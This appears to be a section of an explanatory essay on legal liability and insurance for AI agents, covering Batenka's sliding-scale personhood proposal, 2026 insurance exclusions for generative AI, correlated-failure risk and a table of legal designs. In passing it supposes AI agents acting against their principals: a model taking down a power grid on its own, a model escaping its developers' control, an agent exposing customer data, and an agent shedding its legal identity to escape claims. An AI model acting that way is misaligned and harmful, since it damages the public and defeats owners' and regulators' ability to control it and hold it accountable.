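Legal personhood and its liability shield can both be partial. Nadia Batenka, a law professor at Florida State University, proposes a sliding scale, which the forum post *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* summarizes and criticizes.

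Batenka proposes that the more autonomous, aware or intentional an AI is, the narrower its legal personhood should be and the more its developer should pay for the harm it causes. Many people would expect an AI to gain legal rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, which would shield its developer from more of the liability. Batenka thinks this would give developers the wrong incentive, since they would pay least for the systems they control least.

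In the post's example, one model tells a user how to take down a local power grid, and a later model takes the grid down by itself. On the ordinary scale, the developer is liable for the first but not the second. Batenka's proposal reverses this, which gives the developer a strong reason to test the more independent model thoroughly before releasing it.

This gives developers better incentives, but it is too lenient on the makers of simpler systems. A chatbot that only gives advice can still cause a death, as the parents of the woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT did. Developers could also make a product look less autonomous by having a person click "approve" before each step, even if that person doesn't read what they approve.

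The post raises cases that Batenka's scale does not settle, including a developer that has gone bankrupt, one that nobody can identify, and an AI that another AI created. It also objects to holding developers liable forever for a model that has escaped their control, because they would have to pay for any damage it then did. A legislature could address the bankruptcy case by requiring insurance before the agent starts work, while its developer can still pay for it.

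### What insurers cover in 2026

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots. Such a requirement would now be harder to meet because some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks.

Until recently, ordinary business policies often paid for AI mistakes because they did not mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses in the same accidental way. They excluded those losses from standard policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

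In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another removes cover only for the last of these, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

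The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That describes the model inside almost every current AI agent. The parties could still dispute whether the damage "arose out of" the AI when, for example, a person approved its decision.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that similar exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies, which cover bad advice and careless work, and warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered. A clinic could meet every condition for using a licensed AI and learn only after a lawsuit that no policy covered the harm.

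Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI risks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, pays if an AI mistake leads to an ordinary cyber incident. But these policies are usually written for break-ins. If a company lets an agent into its network to fix security holes and the agent exposes customers' data, there may have been no break-in. Some in the industry are also discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed. Such an exclusion might well apply to the canceled fire policy.

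Insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once, because these can cause very large losses in a single year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents like the one in the warehouses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover them. If all 1,000 run on one model and fail together, there is a 99% chance each year of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. Claims average $100 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

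Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist policies for risks such as models that perform worse than promised or state falsehoods. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring would give Harbor the information to charge careful owners less. But Harbor had raised only $10 million by October, the cost of one accident in the warehouse example, so it would probably need larger insurers to back it.

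Pricing is the weak point of any insurance requirement, because insurers set prices largely from past claims and AI agents have produced few. soniafpearson points out that an agent might also drop its legal identity after a claim and return with a clean record, which would make the premium useless as a deterrent. If an agent can change its identity that easily, a license in its name is of little use to the insurer. The owner's claims history is more reliable, if the regulator records who the owner really is.

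Insurance also cannot repair every kind of harm. An agent that publishes a patient's psychiatric records can pay compensation but, as soniafpearson notes, cannot make the records private again. For such harms, limits on what the agent may do matter more than how much insurance it carries.

### Which designs add a defendant

Licensing an agent does not by itself change who pays. The effect depends on what else the law says about the people behind it.

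| Design | Who pays | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Register that links each agent to a responsible person or company | That person or company | Same defendant, easier to find |
| Medical license for an AI system | The clinician, hospital or developer, depending on the AI's independence | Same defendants, who divide the bill differently |
| Lien on the agent's funds, as on a ship | The funds, plus anyone who is already liable | Adds a source of money, unless the law also caps the owner's liability as it did for ships |
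| Personhood for an agent with no identifiable owner | The agent's capital or insurance | Adds a defendant where there was none |
| Electronic person backed by a fund that limits its contributors' liability | The fund | Replaces the maker or owner above the limit |
| A-corp | The company | Replaces the owner in most cases, but adds a defendant if the owner was untraceable |
| Delaware's AIC | The company, plus an owner that broke the rules or was itself at fault | Replaces the owner in most cases |

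Many owners could already limit their liability by putting an agent into an ordinary limited liability company, so the A-corp and the AIC would not be new in that respect. They may still leave an injured person with one fewer defendant. A human manager or employee who carelessly injures someone is usually liable along with the company, but an AI manager has no assets of its own. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes this as a new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims against the people who run companies.

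A legislature could avoid most of the trouble by adding the agent's liability to everyone else's. The developer, deployer and owner would remain liable wherever they are now, and California's ban on using the AI's autonomy as a defense would still apply. Compulsory insurance would cover cases in which none of them could pay.

Under that rule, it would matter much less whose name was on the license. In the warehouse example, the customers could sue the license holder and, if the owner had been careless, the owner too. An owner who skipped a $40,000 check that would have halved the risk would have trouble denying that it had been careless.
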